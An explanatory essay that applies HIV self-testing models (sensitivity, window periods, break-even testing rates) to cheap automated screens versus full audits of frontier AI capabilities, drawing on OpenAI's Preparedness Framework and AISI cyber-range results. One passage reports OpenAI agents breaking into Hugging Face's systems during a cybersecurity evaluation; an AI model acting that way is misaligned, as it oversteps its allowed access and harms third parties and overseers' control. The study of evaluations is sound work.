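# Cheap Screening Tests in Place of Full Audits of Frontier AI Models: Lessons from HIV Self-Testing

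## Screening tests, confirmatory tests and audits of AI models

A screening test quickly and cheaply sorts a large group of cases into those that need a closer look and those that pass for now. A confirmatory test is slower and costs more, and people act on its result. Doctors have long used both. Companies that build the most capable AI models similarly run automated tests on each new model and reserve long expert assessments for some models. Expert time is scarce in both fields, so a practical question is when a cheap test that misses some cases may stand in for an expensive one.

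HIV testing is a well-studied example. The best-known American self-test costs about $40, according to the National HIV Curriculum's *HIV Diagnostic Testing*, a University of Washington course for clinicians, and gives a result at home in 20 minutes. It also misses some infections, especially recent ones, that a laboratory would find. How much that matters depends on whether the self-test supplements laboratory testing or replaces it. Supplementation means reaching people who would never have gone to a clinic, which adds information and takes nothing away. Under replacement, people use the self-test when they would otherwise have had a laboratory test, so some infections go unnoticed for longer. Epidemiologists have built models to work out when replacement is still worthwhile. AI developers, auditors and regulators face a similar choice whenever an automated evaluation could replace a full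 audit.

### Counting a test's errors

Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that a test detects. The $40 OraQuick In-Home HIV Test works on fluid that users swab from their gums. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Information regarding the OraQuick In-Home HIV Test* puts its sensitivity at about 92%, so about one in twelve infected users can expect a negative result. Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that a test clears. Prevalence is the share of the tested group that is truly positive.

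In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people, 1% have HIV, and everyone takes a test with 92% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. *Rationale and design of FORTH*, the plan for an Australian self-testing trial, gives roughly these figures for OraQuick when untrained people use it.

| | Have HIV | Do not have HIV | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 92 | 10 | 102 |
| Test negative | 8 | 9,890 | 9,898 |
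| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity and specificity run down the columns, which is of little use to somebody holding a result, who doesn't know which column they are in. That person needs the rows. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, here 92 of 102, or 90%. The negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct, 9,890 of 9,898, or 99.9%. As a formula:

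positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence appears in every term, so how reliable the same kit's results are depends on the group tested. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it would find about 9 infected people and give 10 false positives, so more than half of its positives would be wrong. At 10%, 99% of the positives would be right, but the kit would miss 80 infected people, and the chance that a negative result is wrong would be about 1 in 110, up from about 1 in 1,200 at a prevalence of 1%.

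A negative predictive value of 99.9% sounds better than it is, because someone who declared all 10,000 people healthy without testing any of them would be right 99% of the time. For rare and serious conditions, the number to watch is how much a negative result lowers a person's chance of having the condition. Here the chance falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,200, a factor of about twelve, and nearly all of that reduction comes from the test's sensitivity.

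The inputs are also less certain than the table suggests. The 95% confidence interval for OraQuick's sensitivity in the Australian trial plan runs from 84.2% to 96.3%, so the number of missed cases in the table could be anywhere from 4 to 16. The FDA gives specificity as 99.98%, or one false positive in 5,000, compared with the table's 99.9%. The difference may be only a dropped decimal, but the FDA's figure would cut the false positives in the table from 10 to 2. In use, the oral test has done about as well as such calculations suggest. *Assessment of Oral Fluid HIV Test Performance*, a study in 17 drug-treatment clinics in Bangkok, found a positive predictive value of 97.8% and a negative predictive value of 99.9%. The study expressed confidence in a negative result only for people with no recent exposure to HIV.

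### What HIV tests detect, and when

That exception matters because a single sensitivity figure averages over old and new infections. A test can detect old infections very well and still miss the new ones. The infections it misses depend on which marker of infection it detects.

No test can detect HIV for the first 8 to 10 days after infection, because there is too little virus in the blood. The virus's genetic material, RNA, becomes detectable first, followed about a week later by p24, a protein from the core of the virus. Antibodies, the proteins that the immune system makes in response, appear last. The early type, IgM, appears about five days after p24, followed by the longer-lasting type, IgG, which the National HIV Curriculum places 2 to 6 weeks after the first detectable RNA. A test's detection window is the time between infection and when the test can detect it. The windows below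 come from *HIV Testing Overview* (2026), a page on the US government's website HIV.gov that was updated in November 2026.

| Test | What it detects | Usual window after exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleic acid test (laboratory) | Viral RNA | 10 to 33 days |
| Antigen/antibody test (laboratory, blood from a vein) | p24 and antibodies | 18 to 45 days |
| Antigen/antibody test (finger prick) | p24 and antibodies | 18 to 90 days |
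| Antibody test (includes both self-tests approved in the US) | Antibodies | 23 to 90 days |

Each range reflects differences between people. *Prospective Evaluation of HIV Testing Technologies in a Clinical Setting*, the protocol of a US study, cites a median window of 18 days for the laboratory antigen/antibody test, with all specimens testing positive by 44 days. So a test detects half of infections by roughly the lower number in its range and practically all of them by the upper number.

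An oral self-test detects an infection late for two reasons. Most self-tests worldwide detect only IgG, the last marker in the sequence to appear, according to the HIV information service aidsmap. Antibody tests also detect an infection later in oral fluid or finger-prick blood than in blood from a vein. User error seems to be a smaller problem. In a review of 25 studies that aidsmap summarises, self-testers and health workers agreed almost perfectly on results (a kappa of 0.97 or 0.98, where 1 is complete agreement), although some kits gave invalid results fairly often.

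The length of the oral test's window period is somewhat uncertain. OraQuick's manufacturer states three months. The Australian trial plan cites published data in which antibody tests of the same generation detected infection within 25 to 35 days. In the Bangkok study, however, the oral test turned positive within 84 days of the first positive virus test in only 27 of 40 newly infected participants (67.5%), and the virus test itself lags infection by a week or more. The sample was small, and some of those participants were taking tenofovir, a preventive drug that delayed the oral test's response. But the study tracked the oral test itself against virus tests in the same people, so its result is the better guide to what this kind of kit can miss.

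The blind period matters more because newly infected people are probably more infectious than usual. Wood's *Acute and Recent HIV Infection* describes RNA levels that typically peak at about 250,000 copies per millilitre within a few weeks of infection, and cites research in which each tenfold rise in viral load multiplied the risk of transmission by 2.5. Studies attribute about 4 to 9% of new US infections to people in this phase, most of whom don't know they have HIV.

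Researchers disagree about how much more infectious people are in the early phase of HIV infection. The only direct measurement comes from couples in Rakai, Uganda, in which one partner had HIV and the other did not. *Reassessment of HIV-1 Acute Phase Infectivity* (Bellan, Dushoff and colleagues, 2015) re-analysed those data and estimated that the early phase is 5.3 times as infectious as the long phase that follows, but the interval (0.79 to 57) is wide enough to include no difference. The paper's estimate of the total effect is more useful. If infectiousness stayed constant over ten years of untreated infection, the total would be 120 months' worth, and the early phase adds the equivalent of 8.4 months to that. Earlier analyses of the Rakai couples had put the addition at 31 to 141 months. A separate calculation from viral loads gave 5.6 months, with a much narrower interval. Early infection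 is therefore worth detecting, but missing it for a few weeks leads to less transmission than the older estimates implied. The amount also depends on behaviour, since somebody who changes partners quickly exposes more people in those weeks.

People who take PrEP, drugs that prevent HIV, need regular tests to make sure they have not caught the virus. The CDC, the US public health agency, advises against using self-tests for this purpose because they are less likely to detect a recent infection, but it makes an exception when no other test is available.

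Laboratories also miss cases. According to Wood, the standard laboratory procedure finds about 80 to 85% of people in the acute phase. A virus test would find more, but it costs too much for routine use. Researchers instead use it as the reference standard for early infection, meaning the best available test, against which they measure cheaper ones. Like the self-test, the standard laboratory procedure is a compromise between accuracy and cost, though it is a better one.

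A positive self-test needs laboratory confirmation, and aidsmap prefers to call it "reactive" because it shows only that the kit reacted to something in the sample. Confirmation is needed mainly because about one positive in ten is false at 1% prevalence, as the table above shows, and a diagnosis leads to drugs for life. The laboratory starts again with an antigen/antibody test, follows a reactive result with an antibody test that distinguishes the two types of HIV, and uses a virus test if those two disagree. The New York State Department of Health AIDS Institute wants clinicians to stress that a laboratory should repeat negative home results as well. That advice is safe, but anyone who followed it would save no laboratory tests.

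### Thresholds, screens and audits in AI

Developers of frontier AI look for dangerous abilities in their models. A capability threshold is the level of such an ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The thresholds concern abilities that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI then requires safeguards before release. A model can reach "Critical" in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world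 systems without human help. At that level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well.

For AI models, a screening test is a cheap, quick and usually automated evaluation, such as a set of questions or short tasks that a program can score. OpenAI's version is the "scalable evaluation", which measures proxies for a dangerous ability. It has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level of that ability. Domain experts wrote OpenAI's biological evaluations, which cover five stages of making a weapon and include topics such as troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI says it automates evaluations for speed, because it now improves models more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

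OpenAI wants evaluations with "high precision and high recall", though its framework gives no number for either. Precision and recall are the machine-learning terms for positive predictive value and sensitivity, so HIV testers have the same aim.

OpenAI backs up its automated screening tests with what it calls "deep dives". These may include red-teaming, in which experts try to get a model to do harmful work, as well as wet-laboratory studies and assessments by outside evaluators. Deep dives are also used to check that the automated tests measure the right things. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and any other evidence, then recommends what to do. It can find that a model has crossed a threshold, or ask for a deep dive. If the automated scores stay below their indicative thresholds, it may also conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend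 no further action, so a case can close on the automated results before any expert assessment has taken place.

An outside audit goes deeper. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on "deep, secure access to non-public ...". The paper defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Auditors might examine a model's internals, its training process, the company's use of computing power and its governance records, and interview staff. The paper proposes four levels of assurance and regards the lowest as the peak of current practice. At that level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out deliberate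 deception. The upper two levels are not yet feasible. Costs and delays grow with each level, and some findings can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its systems.

Audits of this kind cover much that no set of questions could test, such as whether a company protects its models from theft. A screening test can replace only the part of an audit that measures what a model can do. That part is called a confirmatory audit when it is slow, expensive and led by experts, and its result decides whether people treat the model as dangerous.

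Full audits typically include long agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) consults the National Cyber Security Centre to build "cyber ranges", simulated networks for a model to attack. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved it in none. AISI ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off because it wanted to learn what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get from them. Switching off safeguards is one part of elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model to show its full ability. Once a range exists, a model can attack it without human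 help, so the line between a screening test and an audit is not perfectly sharp. The cost is mostly in the expertise needed to build the network and interpret the result.

OpenAI first judged that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, then gathered more evidence and ran additional evaluations. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet that threshold. A reactive HIV self-test similarly leads to further testing and then to a finding with consequences. OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework in August, the month before the announcement, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

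### Matching the parts

| HIV testing | AI evaluation | What the two share |
|---|---|---|
| Infection | Dangerous capability | Can exist before anybody detects it |
| Self-test | Screen | Cheap and quick, misses some cases |
| Laboratory test | Confirmatory audit | Costs more, needs specialists, misses fewer cases |
| Diagnosis | Determination that a model has crossed a threshold | Triggers a duty to act |
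| Treatment | Safeguards | Limit the harm to others without removing its source |

No published study appears to have applied the HIV calculations to AI audits, so each row of the table is a hypothesis that needs testing before anyone relies on it. Two rows already look doubtful. A person either has HIV or does not, but a capability threshold is a line that people draw across a range of abilities, and OpenAI's committee decides partly by judgement which side a model falls on. The third row assumes that the expensive test comes close to the truth. HIV researchers can check a self-test against a virus test with a known window, but OpenAI treats even a thorough one-time attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may turn out to do, so there is no firm standard for measuring the sensitivity of an AI screen.

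## What HIV models found when self-tests replaced laboratory tests

HIV researchers can measure a cheap test against a firm standard, so they can also calculate how its use would affect an epidemic. *Potential public health benefits of HIV testing occurring at home in Australia* (Guy, Prestage and colleagues, 2015) describes an early calculation for the OraQuick self-test's first year on the American market. In that calculation, 2.8 million people would use the kit, which would detect about 45,000 infections and miss 3,800. People who learned that they had HIV would infect fewer others, preventing more than 4,000 new infections that year.

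The calculation works only if those people would not otherwise have been tested. In any real programme, some people use a self-test instead of a laboratory test, so modellers try to estimate how much extra testing would make up for the laboratory tests they skip.

### Replacement in Seattle

Katz, Cassels and Stekler published the first model of this kind in 2014. It describes men in Seattle who have sex with men, and uses data from a 2003 telephone survey. Men at risk test often in the model, once or twice a year on average according to aidsmap. Clinic tests detect every infection from day 15. The home test detects nothing for three months and 91.7% of infections after that. The researchers compared HIV prevalence, the share of all men in the model who have HIV, after it levels off.

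| Who tests at home, and how often | Window of the home test | HIV prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 18.6% |
| Half of men, same frequency | 3 months | over 23% |
| Half of men, everybody testing twice as often | 3 months | 21% |
| All men, same frequency | 3 months | 27.5% |
| All men, three times as often | 3 months | 22.4% |
| All men, same frequency | 2 months | about 26% |
| All men, same frequency | 1 month | about 21% |

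The model's baseline prevalence is somewhat higher than the roughly 15% observed in Seattle, so the differences between rows are more useful than the levels. Even when men test three times as often, replacing laboratory tests with self-tests leaves prevalence almost four percentage points above the baseline.

More frequent testing helps so little because a home test with a three-month window cannot detect an infection in its first three months, when a man is most infectious, however often he uses it. A man who has a clinic test every six months has roughly a 40% chance of being tested between day 15 and the end of month three of a new infection. In the model, no frequency of home testing with a three-month window brought prevalence back to 18.6%. To return to that level, men had to test 2.6 times as often as before with a two-month window, and 1.2 times as often with a one-month window.

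The result therefore depends heavily on the window, and three months is the manufacturer's figure. aidsmap called it "quite a conservative assumption", because the test probably detects some infections sooner. The evidence conflicts, as the Australian trial plan's 25 to 35 days and the slower detection in Bangkok show. Guy and colleagues, who assumed the Australian figure, came to a more favourable view of replacement. They worked out how many self-tests would miss as few infections as one laboratory test. If one self-test misses 8.33% of infections and each test's errors are independent, then the chance that several tests in a row all miss is:

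chance that X self-tests all miss = (1 − 0.9167)^X

Three self-tests have a combined miss rate of about 0.06%, the same as a single laboratory test. So a man who gives up one laboratory test a year would need three self-tests to match that rate and four to improve on it.

Three is probably too low because errors on repeat tests are unlikely to be independent. A man who misreads the first kit may misread the next, and preventive drugs that delay his antibody response will affect every kit he uses. The formula also leaves out the window, so it counts an infection found in the eleventh month the same as one found in the first.

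Katz, Cassels and Stekler revisited the window with other colleagues in a later model, *Effective strategies to promote HIV self-testing* (Hamilton, Katz and colleagues, 2021). They acknowledged that three months might be too long, citing evidence that a professional version of the oral test can detect 75% of infections by day 45, and tried windows from 2 to 13 weeks. When men in Atlanta replaced half of their clinic tests with self-tests, a 13-week window added 57 infections for every 100,000 people followed for a year, and a 4-week window added 14. Replacement reduced infections only with a two-week window, which is shorter than the four weeks the researchers assumed for Atlanta's clinic tests. The critics were therefore right that the three-month figure exaggerates the harm. But even with a four-week window, close to the Australian figure, replacement still added infections when men tested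 no more often than before.

### A model of the whole country

Viguerie, Gopalappa and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of HIV self-testing on HIV incidence and awareness of status*, built a simpler model at the CDC to find the break-even point directly. It covers American men who have sex with men from 2020 to 2030 and follows only those who have HIV, in four compartments: undiagnosed acute infection, undiagnosed chronic infection, undiagnosed AIDS, and diagnosed HIV. Every man starts in the first compartment and progresses through the next two unless he is diagnosed, which can happen at any stage.

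| Compartment | Average stay without a diagnosis | New infections caused per 1,000 men per month | Baseline testing | Laboratory sensitivity | Self-test sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute, unaware | 60 days | 43 | one test per 85 months | 0.83 | 0 |
| Chronic, unaware | 11.8 years | 7 | one test per 85 months | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| AIDS, unaware | until death | 7 | one test per 21 months | 1.00 | 0.92 |
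| Diagnosed | – | 2 | – | – | – |

Diagnosed men cause fewer infections because about two thirds of them take drugs that suppress the virus enough to leave essentially no risk to their sexual partners. In the model, the acute stage is 5.8 times as infectious as the chronic stage. Over 60 days, this adds the equivalent of nearly ten months of chronic infection, which is close to the 8.4 months in Bellan's re-analysis of the Ugandan couples and much lower than older estimates.

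Self-tests affect the epidemic through the detection rate, the rate at which unaware men in a compartment get a diagnosis. With the paper's Greek letters replaced by plain ones, the equation is:

D = [g × S_self ÷ (1 ÷ ((1 + x) × r) + t)] + [(1 − g) × S_lab × (1 + x) × r]

- D is the detection rate per month.
- r is the testing rate per month before self-tests arrive.
- x is the change in total testing, so 0.1 means 10% more tests of all kinds.
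- g is the share of all tests that are self-tests.
- S_self and S_lab are the sensitivities of the two tests at that stage.
- t is the time to confirmation, the number of months between a positive self-test and a formal diagnosis.

The second bracket covers laboratory tests. It multiplies the total testing rate, (1 + x) × r, by the share of tests done in laboratories, (1 − g), and by sensitivity, the proportion of infections a test detects. In the model, a positive laboratory test is an immediate diagnosis.

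The first bracket covers self-tests. The average wait for a test is 1 divided by the testing rate, and the model adds the delay, t, to that wait. It then divides 1 by the longer wait to get a new rate, which it multiplies by the self-test share and the self-test's sensitivity.

In the chronic stage r is 0.0118, so the average wait is 85 months. Suppose that men replace half of their laboratory tests with self-tests, test no more often than before and confirm a positive result within a month. Self-tests then contribute 0.5 × 0.92 ÷ 86, or about 0.0053, to the detection rate, and laboratory tests contribute 0.0059. The total is about 5% below the original rate, or about 10% below if confirmation takes a year. In the acute stage self-tests contribute nothing, so the detection rate falls by half.

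Viguerie and colleagues first considered pure supplementation, in which men keep all their laboratory tests and add self-tests. If self-tests double the total number of tests and confirmation takes a month, there are 10% fewer new infections over the decade than there would be without self-testing, or about 2,400 fewer a year. The share of men with HIV who know they have it reaches nearly 91% by 2030, up from about 85% before self-testing. If confirmation takes a year, the reduction in new infections is 8%. The delay makes little difference when self-tests add less than about 40% to total testing.

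For each length of delay, they then ran 25,000 random combinations of x and g to find how much total testing would have to increase for new infections to stay level.

| Time to confirmation | 25% of tests are self-tests | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.5% | 7.3% | 11.4% | 15.6% |
| 2 months | 3.8% | 7.9% | 12.5% | 17.2% |
| 3 months | 4.1% | 8.5% | 13.6% | 18.9% |
| 6 months | 4.9% | 10.4% | 16.8% | 23.9% |
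| 12 months | 6.3% | 13.9% | 23.7% | 35.7% |

The number of self-tests needed to make up for each lost laboratory test is fairly stable across these figures. If men took 100 laboratory tests before self-testing, the break-even point for 50% self-tests and a one-month delay is 107.3 tests in all, about 54 of each kind. Men then take 46 fewer laboratory tests and 54 self-tests, which is 1.16 self-tests for each laboratory test lost. The other entries in the one-month row give the same ratio. With a one-year delay, it rises to between 1.3 and 1.36. According to the model, a programme reduces infections if it adds more self-tests than this for each laboratory test it displaces.

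Missing the target does little harm in this model. New infections rise by 4% in the worst case, where men replace every laboratory test with a self-test, test no more often than before, and take a year to confirm a positive result.

Viguerie and colleagues conclude that the delay before confirmation matters more than the quality of the self-test. Averaged over their scenarios, self-testing reduced infections by 2.9% with a 12-month delay and by 4.6% with a one-month delay, a difference of 1.7 points. Raising the self-test's sensitivity from 92% to 96% added 0.4 to 0.5 points to the average reduction, and shortening the window period from 90 to 30 days added at most 0.3. This ranking partly reflects the ranges they chose, because 11 months is a very large change in delay while four points is a modest change in sensitivity. Cutting the delay from three months to one gains only about 0.3 points,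 less than the increase in sensitivity does. A programme in which people wait a year for confirmation should shorten that wait first, but one that already confirms results within three months may gain more from a better test.

The researchers also assume that everybody with a positive self-test eventually goes for confirmation and that nobody takes more risks after a false negative. Both assumptions favour self-testing. But the researchers treat all other tests as laboratory tests, although some are rapid tests at community sites that have weaknesses similar to the self-test's. They think this makes their estimate of the benefits too low.

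### Why the two models disagree

If all men switch to self-tests and test as often as before, the rate of new infections rises by 50% in the Seattle model, from 1.2% to 1.8% of men a year, but by no more than 4% in the national model. Part of the difference comes from the window period, the time after infection before a self-test can detect it, which is three months in the Seattle model and two in the national one. But even when both models use two months, men in the Seattle model would have to test 2.6 times as often as before to keep the rate from rising, compared with 1.16 to 1.36 times as often in the national model.

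Most of the remaining gap probably comes from how often men already test. A man in the national model tests once per 85 months, so he is very unlikely to test during the 60-day acute stage. By the model's rates, laboratory tests catch about 2 of every 100 infections during that stage, so a self-test that catches none of them misses few additional infections. In Seattle, men who test once or twice a year have a 20 to 40% chance of a clinic test during the period when a laboratory test can detect an infection that the home test would miss.

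The effect of a delay also depends on how often a man tests. *Measuring and Increasing HIV Testing among Men Who Have Sex with Men*, a dissertation on testing in the Seattle area, found a median gap between tests of 215 days at one site and 257 days at another. These men had come in for a test, so they test more often than most. For a man who tests every seven months, waiting one more month between tests lengthens the average time to diagnosis by a seventh, and waiting 12 more months nearly triples it. For a man who tests every 85 months, the same delays lengthen it by about 1% and 14%.

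The two testing rates also describe different groups. Viguerie and colleagues inferred theirs from the number of diagnoses each year among men who have HIV and don't know it. Men who test frequently soon leave that group. If half of all new infections occur in men who test twice a year and half in men who test once a decade, the men who test once a decade stay undiagnosed twenty times as long and make up about 95% of undiagnosed men. The average testing rate then looks very low, even though half of new infections occur in frequent testers, who have the most to lose from replacement. A model that gives everybody the average rate will miss that loss. Viguerie and colleagues say their focus on men who already have HIV may explain "some or all" of the difference from earlier findings.

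Their model broadly agreed with PATH 3.0, a much more detailed simulation of HIV in the United States, which is good evidence that four compartments are enough to estimate a national average. The agreement does not settle the question about frequent testers because, for the comparison, PATH used the same self-test sensitivities and an average testing rate that was also low, at one test per 50 months.

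The models also differ on whether delay matters most. Viguerie and colleagues say that the earlier models support their view that it does, but Katz, Cassels and Stekler attributed the rise in prevalence mainly to the window period. In their model, replacing laboratory tests with home tests raises prevalence from 18.6% to 27.5%, and prevalence rises further, to just over 31%, if no home tester starts treatment. Leaving home testers untreated has a proportionally larger effect on new infections, which rise from 1.8% to 3.1% of men a year. Both the window period and follow-up therefore matter a great deal in a group that tests often, but in a group that rarely tests, getting people to test at all matters much more than either.

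### Who uses the self-tests

An average testing rate cannot show what happens when only some kinds of people switch to self-tests. Hamilton and colleagues simulated individual men in Seattle and Atlanta, including their sexual partnerships and HIV tests, week by week for ten years. They sorted the men into four types: non-testers, who never test; opportunistic testers, who test only when offered a test; regular testers, who test at intervals; and risk-based testers, who test after a sexual encounter that worried them.

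The researchers ran nine scenarios in which men replaced between 5% and 50% of some or all clinic tests with self-tests. In Seattle, replacing a quarter of all tests raised infections by 3.7%, and replacing half raised them by 8.6%. In Atlanta, the increases were 0.4% and 1.7%. Men in Atlanta test less regularly, so the difference between the cities fits the explanation above.

Eleven other scenarios kept clinic testing and added more testing to it. The table gives the results for the smaller additions, which were one extra self-test a year or a 10% higher chance of testing after a risky encounter.

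| Who gets extra self-tests | Share of men, Seattle | Share of men, Atlanta | Infections prevented per 1,000 self-tests, Seattle | Infections prevented per 1,000 self-tests, Atlanta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-testers | 2.5% | 3.5% | 2.2 | 8.0 |
| Men who take a test when offered one (all types except non-testers) | 97.5% | 96.5% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Regular testers | 64.9% | 44.0% | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Risk-based testers | 18.8% | 15.5% | −0.7 | −3.1 |

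In the Atlanta model, a kit given to a non-tester prevented more than twenty times as many infections as one given to a regular tester. The model may also include too few non-testers. Hamilton and colleagues cite two national surveys in which 29% and 34% of men who have sex with men had never had an HIV test, although some of those men will presumably be tested later.

The negative figures for risk-based testers are odd, since extra tests should not cause infections. Hamilton and colleagues point to timing, because these men test on average six to nine weeks after a risky encounter, which is too early for a test with a 13-week window, and after a false negative they may not test again until the next scare. That is a good reason not to use an oral self-test after a recent risk. But it fully explains the negative figures only if the self-test replaces some later clinic test, since a man who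 took no test would also have stayed undiagnosed.

Chance may account for some of these results. Hamilton and colleagues ran each scenario 100 times, and the runs varied widely. When men in Seattle replaced half of their tests, 95% of the runs fell between 36% more infections and 19% fewer. The researchers rightly say that this range describes how much one city's epidemic could vary, and that the average is more certain. But an average of 100 such runs still has a margin of error of roughly three percentage points in Seattle and one in Atlanta. Replacing half of all tests increased infections by more than that in both cities. The reported increases from extra tests for risk-based testers, about 1% in Seattle and 0.3% in Atlanta, are smaller than the margin of error, and so is the 2% increase when Seattle's men replaced only 5% of their tests. In Atlanta, doubling the extra tests for everybody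 reduced the number of infections prevented from 68 to 57 per 100,000 people a year, which is hard to explain except as noise.

Where the kits go therefore seems to matter at least as much as how many there are. Kim, Eshun‐Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of HIV self-test distribution modalities to reduce HIV transmission and burden*, simulated six counties in western Kenya over 30 years to compare ways of distributing kits. One way was to give kits to women at antenatal clinics to take home to their male partners.

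### Evidence on total testing

Modellers can calculate the break-even point, but they need data on people's behaviour to tell whether a programme reaches it. *Modelling the Potential Population Impact and Cost-Effectiveness of Self-Testing for HIV* (Cambiano, Napierala Mavedzenge and Phillips, 2014) lists the data needed, including how many people refuse ordinary testing, how many of those would use a kit, how many existing testers would switch, and how many people seek confirmation after a positive result. For several items, including whether first-time testers would choose a kit over a clinic, Cambiano and colleagues could not name a source of data.

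Trials have since answered part of this. Katz, Golden and colleagues randomly assigned 230 HIV-negative men in Seattle to free oral self-tests or testing as usual for 15 months (*HIV Self-Testing Increases HIV Testing Frequency in High-Risk Men*). Viguerie and colleagues put the resulting increase in total testing at 47%. An earlier review of 23 studies, *Can self-testing increase HIV testing among men who have sex with men* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2017), also found that self-testing led men to test more often. Hamilton and colleagues reported a median of five tests a year in another trial, which recruited men online and posted kits to them.

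In the national model, an increase of 47% is enough even if men give up laboratory tests entirely and take a year to confirm a positive result, a case that requires 35.7%. In the Seattle model with a two-month window, it is far below the 160% required if everybody switches. The trial took place in Seattle among men at high risk, who are closer to the population in the Seattle model than to the average undiagnosed American. The 47% is also based on the men's own reports, and their kits were free, whereas a buyer pays about $40.

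The trials also differ from the break-even table in whose tests they count. The table covers only men with undiagnosed HIV, while a trial covers all its participants. A programme could raise total testing by 47% and be no closer to the break-even point if all the extra tests went to men without HIV. A small programme that reached men with undiagnosed HIV could pass the break-even point while barely changing the total.

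The best sign that self-tests reach new people is how many users had never been tested before. In Malawi, counsellors offered kits to more than 16,000 residents, and Cambiano and colleagues report that 76% had used one within a year. Of those users, 43% had never been tested before, compared with only 13% of health workers who used self-tests in Cape Town. In the American trial that posted kits to men, Viguerie and colleagues report that testing increased most among those who had never been tested. But some first-time testers would eventually have gone to a clinic, so the Malawi figure is only an upper limit on the share of users who would never have tested without a kit.

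There is less evidence on how many laboratory tests people give up when they start self-testing. Guy and colleagues cite interviews in which most Australian gay and bisexual men said they would keep going to the clinic, because it also checks for other sexually transmitted infections and offers professional advice. This is encouraging, but the men were predicting their behaviour before they had the kits. A programme could measure the change by recording laboratory visits as well as kits, and by asking new users when they last had a test.

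## Choosing a cheap screen and measuring what it misses

The HIV models all start from a known sensitivity, such as 92% for an established infection. OpenAI's framework gives no such figure for its automated tests, so anyone running similar calculations for AI has to measure it first. The result will depend on which ability the screen tests, what score counts as a positive, and how hard the testers try to draw out that ability.

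### Which ability to look for

An HIV kit reacts to antibodies against one virus, so a general blood count would be a poor substitute, even though it is also cheap. AI screens need a similarly specific target. Scores on tests of general ability rise with nearly every new model, so they can't show whether a model has reached a particular capability threshold.

OpenAI chooses its biology tests by asking what would hold back the people each threshold concerns. The "High" threshold concerns help for novices. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, identifies laboratory skill as one obstacle for them, especially troubleshooting and the tacit knowledge that people pick up only at the bench. All four automated tests for the High threshold measure that. The "Critical" threshold includes helping an expert to develop a dangerous new agent, and OpenAI expects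 the obstacles there to include coming up with creative ideas and designing new pathogens. In the four tests for that threshold, a model has to predict the results of real experiments on proteins and viruses.

These tests are proxies. In one of them, the model has to say how small changes to a well-studied human protein affect its function. OpenAI acknowledges that this is not a biological threat and that the task is narrower than open-ended design, so it thinks a low score may indicate limited ability. That is a sensible way to build a screen. If every dangerous model must have a certain skill, a test of that skill will miss few of them, even if it also flags many harmless models for the audit to clear. But a model might be able to reach the dangerous result without that skill, in which case the test could miss it.

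OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the tests used to assess a threshold separately from "additional informational assessments". Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes some of the company's exploratory tests. One of them, Bio-Probe, uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to test whether a model can predict if an experiment will support a hypothesis. Nearly any biologist would find that ability useful, so it is hard to say which score would indicate danger.

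Some thresholds are hard to screen for. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement if, for example, it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI defines neither a generation of progress nor "several months". It proposes halting development when a model's time horizon, as calculated by the research group METR, reaches two months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This limit is easier to measure but broader, because a model could reach it without speeding up research fivefold.

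Every model that OpenAI's framework covers goes through the full set of scalable evaluations before release. Deep dives can show whether those automated tests work well, but OpenAI sets no fixed schedule for them and calls only for "periodic" ones.

This two-tier design dates from April 2025, and the rewrite of the framework may change it. OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026, when it published a separate document on compliance with new laws. Then its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced changes that concern monitoring, alignment and security during training more than how tests sort models. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the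 framework by early December, and its November system card still used the High and Critical thresholds.

### Setting the cut-off

OpenAI takes most of its cut-offs for the High biology threshold from the scores of human experts. The table shows them with Astra's results.

| Test | Questions | Cut-off | Basis for the cut-off | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
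| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | About the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA (published procedures) | 108 | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | The experts' most common answers | 63.3% | 90.0% |
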